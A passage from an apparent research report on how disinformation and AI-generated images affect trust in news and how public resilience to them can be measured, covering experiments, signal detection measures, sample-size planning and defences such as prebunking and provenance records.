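Of the readers who took the SZ quizzes, 94 percent were subscribers and about half were 60 or older. They had also agreed to take a newspaper's survey. They rated their trust in X and TikTok at about 0.25 out of 3, less than a tenth of their rating for SZ. They therefore had an obvious source to turn to, and few audiences favour one source so clearly.

The experiment includes some less devoted readers. *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), the registration of the first trial, includes a planned comparison of heavy and light users but no prediction about which would react more. Heavy readers, with more than 11 visits a day, increased their visits by about 2 percent. Light readers, with about one visit every three days, showed no increase in visits and no significant gain in retention. But the estimate is so imprecise that their visits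 could have risen or fallen by a fifth, so it is unclear whether the quiz left them indifferent or affected them as it did other readers.

Results look more encouraging for readers who struggled. *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news* (Price, 2025), a summary for a publishers' trade body, reports that readers who had the most trouble with the images did not lose confidence in SZ and raised their daily visits by 4 percent in the first days. In the 2026 results, too, only readers who found the quiz hard visited significantly more. However, the difference between them and the other readers could easily be due to chance. The researchers also did not assign difficulty at random, so people who admit that a quiz was hard may differ in other ways, such as being more willing to rely on experts.

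The quiz was also a friendly warning from SZ to its own readers. It told them in about four minutes that pictures can deceive them, and it may have suggested that the newspaper knew how to deal with the problem. A hostile campaign would go on for months and could attack the newspaper itself, for example with counterfeit pages like those of Doppelganger. In the model, that would raise α as readers perceive it, which could reverse the result.

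In a British experiment, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. On average, the type of image made little difference to whether people wanted the outlet's newsletter, and many could not correctly recall where the picture came from. But people who believed the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and thought less of the outlet, even when the photograph was real. The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not the beliefs, so some of these people may have suspected the picture because they already disliked the outlet. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Miotto, Priante and Li, 2025) also links drawing attention to deepfakes on social media with lower credibility and less sharing of reliable news.

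### People who turn away from the news

Studies of the general public find more withdrawal than the SZ experiment did. Ariel Hasell, a communication researcher at the University of Michigan, and a colleague surveyed the same American adults three times during the 2020 presidential election. People who felt more misinformed online tended to become more tired of the news and to avoid it more. The University of Michigan's *Feelings of misinformation lead to more news avoidance* reports that feeling misinformed was more common among conservatives and users of conservative media, and less common among people who were interested in politics, knew more about it, or used nonpartisan news.

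Among people who felt misinformed, strong Democrats relied more on nonpartisan outlets, while strong Republicans used less news of every kind, including conservative news, according to the Center for Political Studies' *More feelings of misinformation, more news avoidance, U-M study shows* (2024). The Democrats behaved like SZ's subscribers. Many Republicans distrust the mainstream press, so they may have had no source that seemed worth the extra effort. Hasell has suggested that low trust in American institutions contributes to the effect, and doubts that it would appear in a country that trusts its news media more. That would help explain why the American and German results differ, although the two studies also used different methods. The survey followed people who already felt misinformed, so it could not show that the feeling caused them to avoid the news.

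An American experiment from December 2024 tested the causal claim more directly. In *It's All Fake News!*, Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues (2025) had 637 adults read a short story about an invented town. In different versions, the news media reported a health crisis there accurately, made honest mistakes about it, or lied. A control group read about the town's harvest festival instead. Everyone then rated how often they intended to get news from various sources in the coming week, from 1 (never) to 7 (six or seven days).

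Intended use of television news and newspapers averaged 3.05 after the story about honest mistakes and 3.14 after the story about lies, compared with 3.50 after the story about accurate reporting. Rasul and colleagues conclude that perceived falsehood reduces news use, but most of the gap seems to come from the accurate story making people keener on the news. The festival group scored 3.18, and neither story about false reporting differed significantly from that. For social media news, the story about honest mistakes did lower intended use compared with the festival story, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.046).

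Rasul and colleagues expected people who lost faith in traditional news to turn to AI tools such as ChatGPT, but found the opposite. They suggest that cynicism about one source spreads to others, a claim the helplessness argument depends on. Their averages don't support this well. Intended use of AI for news averaged 3.11 after the festival story and 2.65 to 2.75 after the stories about false reporting in traditional media, but it was lower still, at 2.57, after the story in which traditional media got everything right. Cynicism can't explain that last result, but perhaps any story about journalists made people think of news as something journalists produce.

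All of these studies concern Americans or Europeans who had many sources to choose from. *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025), an interview study with low-income adults, describes people who had lost money, been publicly shamed or fallen out with friends and relatives because of false content. Several had become good at recognizing edited videos and other tricks, but the constant vigilance exhausted them. One participant said that after so many lies "it becomes difficult to believe even the truth", and another had settled for content that matched their existing beliefs. A few interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that people may withdraw because checking takes too much effort rather than because they believe it fails, as in the example where the newspaper took 0.7 in effort to check.

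### Cynicism and political participation

Avoiding the news is also an imperfect sign of helplessness. Helplessness requires both that people expect checking to fail and that they have stopped checking, and the studies above measured at most one of these.

There is even less evidence that exposure stops people from acting. Lee cites work by Hasell and Audrey Halversen reporting that people who lose confidence in their ability to tell true from false tend to avoid political discussion as well as news. This could reduce participation, since people often hear about meetings and protests from others. But the SZ researchers did not record political activity, and Rasul and colleagues examined only plans for using the news. The closest to a direct test comes from Eady and colleagues, who found no meaningful relationship between exposure and a measure of voting that included staying at home. Their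 study covered one election and a campaign that mostly reached enthusiastic partisans, who are among the people least likely to stay at home.

In research on cynicism, it can be hard to tell cause from effect. *The Role of Self-Efficacy and Intellectual Humility* (2025) relates cynicism about the media to how many deepfakes people think they have encountered. Cynical people are probably quicker to call a video a deepfake, so they would report more exposure even if they had seen the same videos as everyone else. Experiments avoid this problem, and at least one is somewhat reassuring. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 749 American adults received one of five briefings, and those who learned about common manipulation strategies did not become more cynical.

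## How resilience can be measured

Many studies of disinformation count how many false claims people believe. By that measure, someone who believes nothing gets a perfect score, and an operation that made people reject true news would seem to have made them more resilient. A better test includes true items as well as false ones, and measures whether people still check claims and act on what they learn.

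### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well people distinguish true news from false and how readily they accept news of either kind. Suppose an audience accepts 80 percent of true news items and 30 percent of false ones before an operation, and 60 percent of true items and 13 percent of false ones afterwards.

The first step is to convert each percentage into a *z* score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. A share of 50 percent has a *z* of 0, and 80 percent has a *z* of 0.842. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give methods for calculating the usual measures, including these two:

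*d′* = *z*(true items accepted) − *z*(false items accepted)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(true items accepted) + *z*(false items accepted)]

Discernment is *d′*, which is zero for someone who can't tell true from false at all. Response bias is *c*, which is positive when people lean towards answering "false".

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *z* for true items | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| *z* for false items | −0.524 | −1.126 |
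| Discernment (*d′*) | 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37 | 0.253 + 1.126 = 1.38 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −½ × (0.842 − 0.524) = −0.16 | −½ × (0.253 − 1.126) = 0.44 |
| Accuracy if 50% of news is true | 75% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy if 90% of news is true | 79% | 63% |

The audience is as good at telling true from false as before, but it has become much more suspicious. (Papers differ on the sign of *c*. *Misinformation effects in an online sample* uses the convention above, while in *Echoes of Doubt* a negative score means a leaning towards "false".)

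The last row of the table shows the fall in accuracy when 90 percent of news is true. Before the operation, the audience believes 80 percent of true items and rejects 70 percent of false ones, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79 percent. Afterwards it believes 60 percent of true items and rejects 87 percent of false ones, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 87 = 63 percent. For every 100 items, the audience believes 1.7 fewer falsehoods but rejects 18 more truths. A researcher who counted only believed falsehoods would report that the audience's error rate had fallen by more than half. A test with equal numbers of true and false items would show almost no change in accuracy.

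Suspicion can be justified. The same shift would make the audience more accurate if fewer than 46 percent of the items it met were true, as might happen on a badly flooded channel. It could also make sense when believing a falsehood does more than ten times as much harm as rejecting a truth, as with an offer from a possible swindler. Researchers therefore need to know what people encounter before they can call a response bias excessive.

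In most experiments, people can tell true news from false but err on the side of disbelief. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and they were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news by 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay argue that increasing belief in true news may therefore do more good than further reducing belief in false news, particularly because most of the news people see is true.

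However, the size and direction of that bias depend on the headlines. Nearly all the studies used false stories that fact-checkers had already picked out, and these may be unusually easy to reject. Three American studies, with 10,170 participants, instead collected fresh headlines automatically, and found lower discernment and a leaning towards belief. A single reading of *c* is therefore weak evidence of how suspicious a population is, but a change in *c* on comparable headlines is much better evidence.

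### Rating scales and short tests

Many researchers measure discernment by asking people to rate headlines from 1 to 7 and subtracting the average rating for false items from the average for true ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, illustrate the problem with this measure using an example from university marking. When Higham moved from Canada to Britain, he had to lower his average essay mark from about 70 to about 62 percent because British academics mark more strictly, but he hadn't changed his mind about which essays were good.

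Survey participants can likewise change how they use a scale without changing what they think. Higham and colleagues modelled three groups with identical discernment who used a seven-point scale differently. The difference between average ratings for true and false items was 1.00 for a group that used the whole scale, 1.18 for a group that gave lower ratings, and 2.18 for a group that mostly answered 1 or 7. Higham and colleagues recommend instead measuring the "area under the curve", which is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It varied by only 0.019 across the three groups. For the audience in the worked example, it would be about 83 percent.

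The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed one experiment on an educational game, the apparent gain in discernment disappeared and only greater suspicion remained. The same ambiguity affects *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, in which pupils who scored high on open-minded thinking gave lower ratings to both true and false news. They might have been indiscriminately doubtful, or just stricter in how they used the rating scale. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, used signal detection on adults and found that open-minded thinkers were better at telling true from false.

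The best-known ready-made test comes from *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* by Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023). They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write false headlines and took true ones from reputable outlets. In the full version, people sort 20 headlines, half of them true, into real and fake. The test gives scores for overall discernment, recognizing real and fake news (scored separately), distrust and naivety. Maertens and colleagues checked its structure on 7,674 people and published norms for Britain and the United States, so researchers can compare a new sample with the general population.

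The MIST works better for groups than for individuals. With ten true and ten false items, a person whose *d′* is 1.37 has a margin of error of about 1.2 either way. The eight-item version is even less reliable. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to identify the psychological factors associated with conspiracy theory*, which tested about 2,500 people, the score for wrongly rejecting true headlines had a reliability of only 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. That suggests more than half the variation between people was noise, and this score matters most for detecting a confusion operation. One of the true headlines, "Republicans Divided in Views of Trump's Conduct, Democrats Are Broadly Critical", will also mean less to people as time passes.

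Some tests are even shorter. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used four true items and only two false ones, so each person could only score 0, 50 or 100 percent on the false items. It reported a *d′* of 0.33, although the average rates it gives imply about 0.74. The gap probably comes from the adjustments the formula needs when someone scores 0 or 100 percent.

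A single figure for response bias can also hide partisanship. Hubeny and colleagues therefore add a third quantity, "myside bias", which is how much more readily people accept claims that suit their views. Suppose an audience has a *c* of 0 for all political news. A polarizing operation might move *c* to −0.5 for congenial news and 0.5 for uncongenial news, leaving the average at 0. A confusion operation would raise both values. Comparing the two values helps distinguish polarization from confusion, which national averages of belief can't do. Hubeny and colleagues found that general readiness to accept claims and myside bias each explained much of the difference in who believed falsehoods. Neither had a robust link to any of the 15 traits they measured, so researchers will have to measure readiness and myside bias directly.

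### From judging headlines to acting

Resilience also includes recovering from an operation and acting on accurate beliefs, so tests of headlines cover only part of it. The table lists a fuller set of measures.

| Measure | Scale or test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 20-item MIST, scored as *d′* or area under the curve | Headlines go out of date, and people may recognize them |
| Response bias | *c* from the same answers, for congenial and uncongenial news | The best level depends on how much of the news people meet is true |
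| Calibration of confidence | A percentage of certainty for each answer | Someone who knows nothing can be well calibrated |
| Trust that tracks reliability | Gap between trust in reliable and unreliable outlets | Somebody has to decide which outlets are reliable |
| Perceived ability to find out | Scales of efficacy or helplessness | People may misjudge their ability |
| Actual checking | Recorded visits to news sites, or clicks on evidence | People skip checks for many reasons |
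| Willingness to act | Political efficacy questions, donations, signatures | Giving up may be a sound decision |

People are well calibrated if they are right about 80 percent of the time when they say they are 80 percent sure. On a test with equal numbers of true and false items, a person who answers "50 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but tells researchers nothing. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, avoids this problem by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25, while someone who is always 80 percent sure and right 80 percent of the time scores 0.16. Researchers should report both calibration and the Brier score, because an operation that makes people equally less certain and less accurate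 might not change their calibration.

A measure of trust needs to compare sources, because a fall in trust may be sensible if it mostly affects bad ones. In the control group of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment, trust in the newspaper and in public television averaged about 2.9 out of 3, while trust in *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok averaged about 0.5. Campante and colleagues' figures imply that the AI quiz lowered the first average by 0.02 and the second by 0.04. Readers who took the quiz therefore trusted both groups of sources slightly less, but distinguished between them at least as well. The method works less well near the ends of the scale, because readers who already give TikTok a zero can't give it a lower score.

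Willingness to act is the measure closest to demoralization. Survey researchers have long asked whether people agree with statements such as "People like me don't have any say about what the government does." The answers are easy to compare across years, but they are about government in general, while an operation may concern one war or one election. Inviting people to donate or sign a petition tests behaviour more directly. Neither method shows whether a discouraged person has been misled. A volunteer who quits after an accurate report about a power station would look demoralized on both, so researchers also need to ask how likely people think success is and compare their answers with the evidence.

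### Whether any scale measures helplessness

No established scale seems to measure both halves of epistemic helplessness, the belief that checking will fail and the decision to stop checking. Measures of confidence cover a related idea. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* uses four statements about current issues, including one on whether people feel they understand the important issues facing their country. Answers to the four statements are consistent with one another (reliability of 0.84). But people can lack a good understanding of an issue and still be sure they could look it up.

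The closest match is a scale of "informational learned helplessness" from a Russian study by Erik Nisbet and Olga Kamenchuk. CCPP, the Northwestern University research centre both are affiliated with, presents the study as a partial explanation for Russians' reluctance to be vaccinated against COVID-19. In June 2020 a polling company asked 1,600 Russians by telephone whether they agreed with four statements, partly adapted from a general test of learned helplessness. The scale's reliability was 0.81.

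People who felt more helpless were more likely to think that COVID-19 was no more dangerous than flu. Better sources also seemed to help only the people who felt least helpless. In that group, those who relied heavily on online media were less likely to hold this belief than those who seldom used them (42 percent against 60 percent). Among people with average or high helplessness, reliance on online media made no significant difference.

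The scale measures how helpless people feel, not whether they have stopped looking for information. The survey had a response rate of 3.9 percent, and because it was taken only once, it can't show whether helplessness led to false beliefs or the other way round. Nisbet and Kamenchuk treated helplessness as a stable trait, so before using the scale to track an operation, researchers would have to show that scores change when people's circumstances do. They would also need to check people's beliefs against well-established facts. The study counted the belief that the virus came from a laboratory as false, but the virus's origin is still in dispute.

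There is little research on people who stop looking for information. *Information avoidance* (Hicks et al., 2024) describes the research as fragmentary and notes that no journal issue or conference is devoted to the subject. Researchers can start by counting visits to news sites or clicks on a fact-check, but a person who doesn't click may be bored, busy or already well informed rather than demoralized.

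Payment could separate these reasons and also measure *q*, people's estimate of the chance that checking would settle a question. Suppose a participant asks for €2 to search for ten minutes if payment is guaranteed, and €4 if it depends on finding the right answer. That implies a *q* of 0.5. If the participant still asks for €2 guaranteed after an operation but now wants €20 for the conditional payment, *q* has fallen to 0.1, whereas boredom would have raised both amounts.

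Unlike the existing scales, this test would measure belief through behaviour. It would need validation first, because some people dislike gambling and would ask for more regardless of their *q*, and others might doubt their own search skills but not that an answer exists. Asking a second group to bet on whether a professional fact-checker could find the answer would help distinguish those two kinds of doubt.

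### Comparing countries

Some researchers rate the resilience of whole countries. In *Resilience to Online Disinformation* (2020), the communication researchers Edda Humprecht, Frank Esser and Peter Van Aelst compared 18 Western democracies on conditions including polarization, populist communication, trust in news, the strength of public broadcasting and social media use for news. They placed the northern European countries in a group with high resilience, and the United States and several southern European countries in groups with low resilience.

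The Media Literacy Index, from the Open Society Institute in Sofia, ranks European countries, and Finland usually comes first. In the 2023 edition, press freedom ratings made up 40 percent of the score and international school test results another 40 percent. The rest came from higher education, trust in other people and online participation in government. Despite its name, the index includes no test of whether adults can judge news.

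Both indices record conditions that ought to help people resist disinformation, not how well they resist it. They may be useful for deciding where to strengthen schools or public broadcasting. But these conditions change over years, so the scores can't show what happened in the month after an attack. A national score can also hide the fact that a linguistic minority has few reliable outlets in its own language.

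Few studies have checked such indices against what people believe. Karimova (2023), in a master's thesis at McGill University, applied the framework to survey data about the war in Ukraine and argued that its established factors are only part of the explanation. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* reports a larger test, a 2022 survey of 19,037 people in 19 European and American countries. People in countries with a freer press were better at judging pro-Russian claims, but they also showed different response biases for pro-Russian and anti-Russian claims, in line with the dominant account in their media. An index that counts only the skill would miss this difference in bias.

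The number of countries matters more here than the number of respondents. With 19 countries, a correlation between an index and an outcome has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant. The true correlation would have to be about 0.6 for a study to have an 80 percent chance of finding it. Countries with a free press also tend to be rich and well educated, and 19 cases are too few to separate these influences.

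A country can look weak on a resilience index and strong in experiments. Humprecht and her colleagues rated the United States as low in resilience, but Pfänder and Altay found higher discernment in American samples than in samples from elsewhere, by 0.23 standard deviations. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the other samples included many countries outside the 18 democracies in the index and people judged different headlines.

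Institutions may also suffer when individual citizens do not. *Truth Decay and National Security*, a RAND paper (Williams and McCulloch, 2023), distinguishes effects on individuals, institutions, society and shared norms. Disputes over facts might, for example, slow a legislature during a crisis or make it harder for an army to recruit. The paper draws on existing research and discussions with 33 RAND experts, and identifies large gaps in the evidence. Decision times and recruitment figures would be natural measures, although many other things affect them.

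### Following people through an operation

A better study would follow the same people from before an operation until after they had recovered. Operators often become active before elections, as Operation Overload did in Germany in 2026, so researchers can recruit a panel months ahead. Two surveys before the operation would show whether scores were already changing. Researchers could survey the panel again within days of a known event, such as the release of a widely seen fake, and then after two, four, eight and sixteen weeks.

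Each survey would need new headlines, because people tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before. Researchers would have to pretest the headlines and randomly assign sets of them to respondents in each wave. Otherwise, they could mistake a harder set of headlines for a loss of discernment.

Participants' reports of what they have seen are unreliable because suspicious people are quicker to call something a fake. With consent, researchers could record exposure through a browser extension or copies of participants' data from the platforms. Campante and colleagues used tracked visits from three weeks before their quiz to compare each reader's behaviour before and after it, which is a good model for measuring checking. Recorded exposure still isn't random, so the comparison would be far stronger if a platform hid the operation's posts from some randomly chosen participants.

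People who give up on the news may also stop answering surveys about it. In a hypothetical panel of 1,000, an operation raises the number of people who feel helpless from 200 to 300. If half of them and a tenth of the others then drop out, 150 of the remaining 780 feel helpless. The researchers would report a fall from 20 percent to 19 percent, when the true figure had risen to 30 percent. To limit this error, they could pay participants more for the later surveys, try hard to reach people who left, and compare the panel with a fresh sample at the end.

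### How many people a study needs

Small effects require large samples. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)²

The figure 1.96 comes from testing at 5 percent significance, and 0.84 from requiring an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile, takes about 1,570 people per group. Halving the effect to 0.05 quadruples that number to about 6,280. A two-group survey of 1,683 people, the size of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* team's February 2026 follow-up, can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.14 or more.

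A study needs more participants when the groups it compares are unequal in size. If only 10 percent of participants encounter an operation, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them and the others takes about 8,700 people in total, compared with 3,140 when the groups are equal. If only 1 percent encounter it, detecting the same difference takes about 79,000. The Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign had a concentrated audience, which suggests that the 1 percent case is realistic. Researchers may do better to recruit extra people from the communities an operation targets than to enlarge a national sample.

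A study needs fewer participants if it also tests them at baseline. If people's scores before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score reduces the required sample by about half, from 1,570 to 800 per group. The saving is smaller if the test is unreliable. Scores for true headlines on the short MIST have a reliability of 0.47, so scores before and after can hardly correlate at more than 0.47, which would reduce the sample by only 22 percent.

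Sample size also affects how quickly people seem to recover. Suppose an operation increases suspicion by 0.2 standard deviations and the effect halves every two weeks. It would be 0.1 after two weeks and 0.05 after four. A study with 1,570 people per group would probably still detect the effect at two weeks but not at four. A study half that size would probably miss it by the second week, and so might make the same population look more resilient.

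Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as recovery, for example that the 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely within 0.05 standard deviations of the comparison group. Meeting that standard would require about 3,070 people in each group, even if the estimated difference were exactly zero. Researchers could also estimate the rate of decline from all the surveys together instead of testing each one separately.

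### Exposing people to false material

A large study can spread a lot of false information. If two groups of 6,280 people each rated ten false headlines in four surveys, they would see false headlines about 500,000 times, close to the 557,000 views of the fake rabbi's video on TikTok. The researchers would tell participants which items were false, but corrections don't always fully remove a claim's influence.

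Correcting participants after every survey protects them best, but it also trains them, so they become less like the public they represent. Waiting until the end of the study reduces this problem but leaves them misinformed for months. Immediate correction seems the better choice, with a fresh group taking only the final survey. Comparing the two groups would show how much the training mattered and whether repeated questions about fake news had made the panel suspicious. Pfänder and Altay point out that merely asking people to judge accuracy may make them pay more attention to it.

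Researchers can reduce the risk further by choosing falsehoods that would do little harm if people kept believing them. False medical advice and false accusations against real people are poor choices. Stories about invented towns are safer, but researchers can't use them to learn how people react to a war they are living through. A fake video of a weeping soldier could still distress someone with a son at the front, even after they are told it is fake.

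Hiding real material is usually easier to justify than showing it, but the platform would knowingly leave a hostile operation's posts in front of the comparison group. If it can't remove everything at once, it could clean people's feeds in random order, and researchers could compare those whose turn came early with those whose turn came later. Nobody would wait longer than the work required. However, this method would measure only the effect of short delays, and a platform able to remove every post immediately would have no good reason to delay.

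## Defences and their side effects

A warning that only makes people more suspicious partly achieves the aim of a confusion operation, so a good defence should not discourage people from accepting what is true.

### Warnings and training

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested common kinds of warning on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, then rated three true statements and two invented ones from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The table shows how much each kind of post changed the ratings compared with a control group. A dash means no significant change.

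| Posts | False statements, US | True statements, US | False statements, Poland | True statements, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
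| The same, with a note that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The abstract says all the interventions reduced belief in false information, but in Poland only the fact-checks did.

Fact-checks did best overall. In the United States, they were the only posts that improved discernment, measured as the gap between ratings of true and false statements. In Poland, none of the posts improved discernment, and ordinary news coverage of misinformation made it worse.

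Even a useful fact-check can do net harm if nearly everything people read is true. The American fact-check that stressed who made the claim lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points and of true ones by 0.11. If it had the same effect on everything a reader saw, and doubting a true statement were as bad as believing a false one, it would help only readers who saw at least 23 percent false items, a much larger share than most people see.

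When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects, both harmful and beneficial, had disappeared. Even at the start, most of the posts had no effect on trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions. In an *Author Correction* the following month, the researchers formally declared funding from Meta, Facebook's owner, which they had previously mentioned only in the acknowledgements.

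*Echoes of Doubt*, a University of Amsterdam experiment with 897 Canadian adults, tested a warning about generative AI. One group watched a two-minute video about making a fake news story in which a court convicts Vladimir Putin of war crimes. A second group watched AI produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made, had happened.

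The disinformation video raised the odds of answering "fake" by 16 percent, enough to move someone from a 50 to a 54 percent chance of giving that answer. It did so for genuine and fake items alike, and discernment did not improve. The evidence for a general shift towards suspicion is fairly weak, because a separate comparison of response bias across the three groups was not significant (*p* = 0.117). Participants could barely tell the items apart to begin with, so the test could not have shown much of a decline in discernment. The video gave no advice on how to spot a fake. Most people who watched it said it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

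In *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology* (2024), the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris describes an extreme case of training that led someone to reject genuine messages. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, held out on a Philippine island for about thirty years after 1944. His instructors had taught him to watch for faked messages, so he dismissed newspapers, signed family photographs and even his brother, who sang to him through a microphone. When his brother's voice cracked with emotion, Onoda took it as proof that the singer was an impersonator.

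### Training that helps people accept true news

Some training avoids this problem. In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust*, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) gave 3,919 Americans tips that encouraged scepticism of false news, trust in true news, or both. All three versions improved discernment. The mixed version lowered acceptance of false news and raised acceptance of true news. It worked best when 75 percent of the items were true, the most realistic share they tested. The tips that encouraged trust also raised trust in traditional media.

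Ordinary tips for spotting fake news have had mixed results. In *Brief and Effective*, Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol (2026) found that tips helped a representative sample of Slovak adults discern fake news about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, tips made American adults more sceptical of accurate as well as inaccurate cancer news.

Researchers disagree most about "prebunking", which prepares people for manipulation before they meet it, often with a game or a short video. Two large reanalyses, both of which separated discernment from response bias, came to opposite conclusions:

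- Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general.
- *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (2025) pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Prebunking made people more suspicious without improving discernment.

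The collections differ because the second also included media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to older people. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that supporters of the method produced the favourable analysis from their own experiments. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that one of the best-known games helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, said it was not yet clear whether such methods improved discernment or only raised suspicion, and were collecting raw data from many teams to find out.

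Part of the dispute is about test design. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that a study can create scepticism by showing people more false items than true ones. That can't explain the results from Hoes and colleagues, who used more true statements than false, or from the Canadian experiment, which used equal numbers. Other studies couldn't have found the side effect because they didn't measure it. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 40 studies and 85,373 people, but its only outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and whether they would share it.

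In the less favourable of the two reanalyses, paying people for correct answers improved discernment without raising suspicion. This fits Pfänder and Altay's argument that most people can already recognize typical false news but don't always make the effort. Nobody can pay the whole public to be careful, but quicker checks would also make the effort more worthwhile.

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a German trial of two ways to teach people to check information, with a representative sample of 2,666 adults. One group learned "lateral reading", which means leaving a site to see what others say about it, and another learned to search for evidence about a claim. The gains in discernment were small and not all significant, and after two weeks the trained groups did no better than the control group. But both trained groups seemed to search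 for more information. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, and searching raised trust in trustworthy ones. These changes would be desirable in people at risk of epistemic helplessness, although a single lesson evidently isn't enough to make the gain in discernment last.

### RAND's advice

Paul and Matthews ended their 2016 paper on the firehose of falsehood with advice on countering it. In a talk RAND summarized later that year, Paul said, "Don't try to fight the firehose of falsehood with the squirtgun of truth," and wanted to give the audience "raincoats" instead. The advice included getting accurate information out first, warning people about the methods of manipulation, and countering the effects of propaganda instead of each claim.

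Some evidence supports publishing accurate information first, since repetition makes true statements more believable as well as false ones. But an honest government has to find out what happened, while a propagandist can invent a story at once. The Dutch Safety Board took 15 months to publish its conclusions on the downing of flight MH17. Officials who guess in the meantime may have to retract their statements, which damages trust in a source people will need later. Governments can still be the first to say what they know, what they don't know, and when they expect to know more.

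Officials can respond faster when they foresee a particular lie. On 2 March 2022 a Ukrainian government centre warned that Russia might release a deepfake of Zelenskyy surrendering, and one appeared two weeks later. The video had weaknesses of its own, so nobody can say how much the warning contributed to its failure. In February 2022 American officials said that Russia planned to film a staged Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. They gave reporters no evidence, and no such film became a major part of Russia's case for war. The warning may have deterred Russia, or the plan might have come to nothing anyway. Disclosures like this encourage the public to trust officials without checking, which is a poor habit.

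A September 2016 RAND commentary proposed warning people through annual State Department reports that would name outlets such as RT. It also argued that refutations published after the fact get little attention. Later evidence on corrections is mixed. Fact-checks did better than the other warnings in experiments by Hoes and colleagues. But in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their finding that attempts to debunk false claims about science fail on average, which critics dispute.

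No experiment seems to have compared countering an operation's effects with countering its claims. Countering effects is most useful against demoralization, because it works even if the claims are true. A government whose citizens are losing heart over a heating shortage can repair the heating and publish a realistic schedule, whether or not it also debunks a deepfake about the shortage. The Ukrainian polls on giving up territory offer indirect support, since opinion shifted mostly during real setbacks. The danger is that officials may try to raise morale regardless of the facts. If they mislead residents about the winter to persuade them to stay, those residents will be no better informed than if an enemy had misled them into leaving.

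### Provenance records and trusted sources

Onoda finally believed the war was over when Japan sent his former commander to relieve him of duty. Better-made photographs would probably not have persuaded him, but he trusted his commander's word. Source-based defences try to give audiences a similar reason to believe something without having to judge it by how it looks.

A provenance record is a signed account of where a file came from. The main standard is Content Credentials, from a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed in 2021. A camera that supports it computes a digital fingerprint of each photograph, then signs the fingerprint and details such as the time with a secret key. Editing software can add a signed note of each change. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

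A valid record proves that somebody with the key signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed content since. If a reconnaissance drone had signed its footage of Bilyi Kolodyaz, the version with an added Russian soldier would not have matched the signature. But a record can't prove that a caption gives the right place, or that the scene was genuine, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen or of actors pretending to surrender. Keys and cameras can fail too. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make it sign a picture it hadn't taken.

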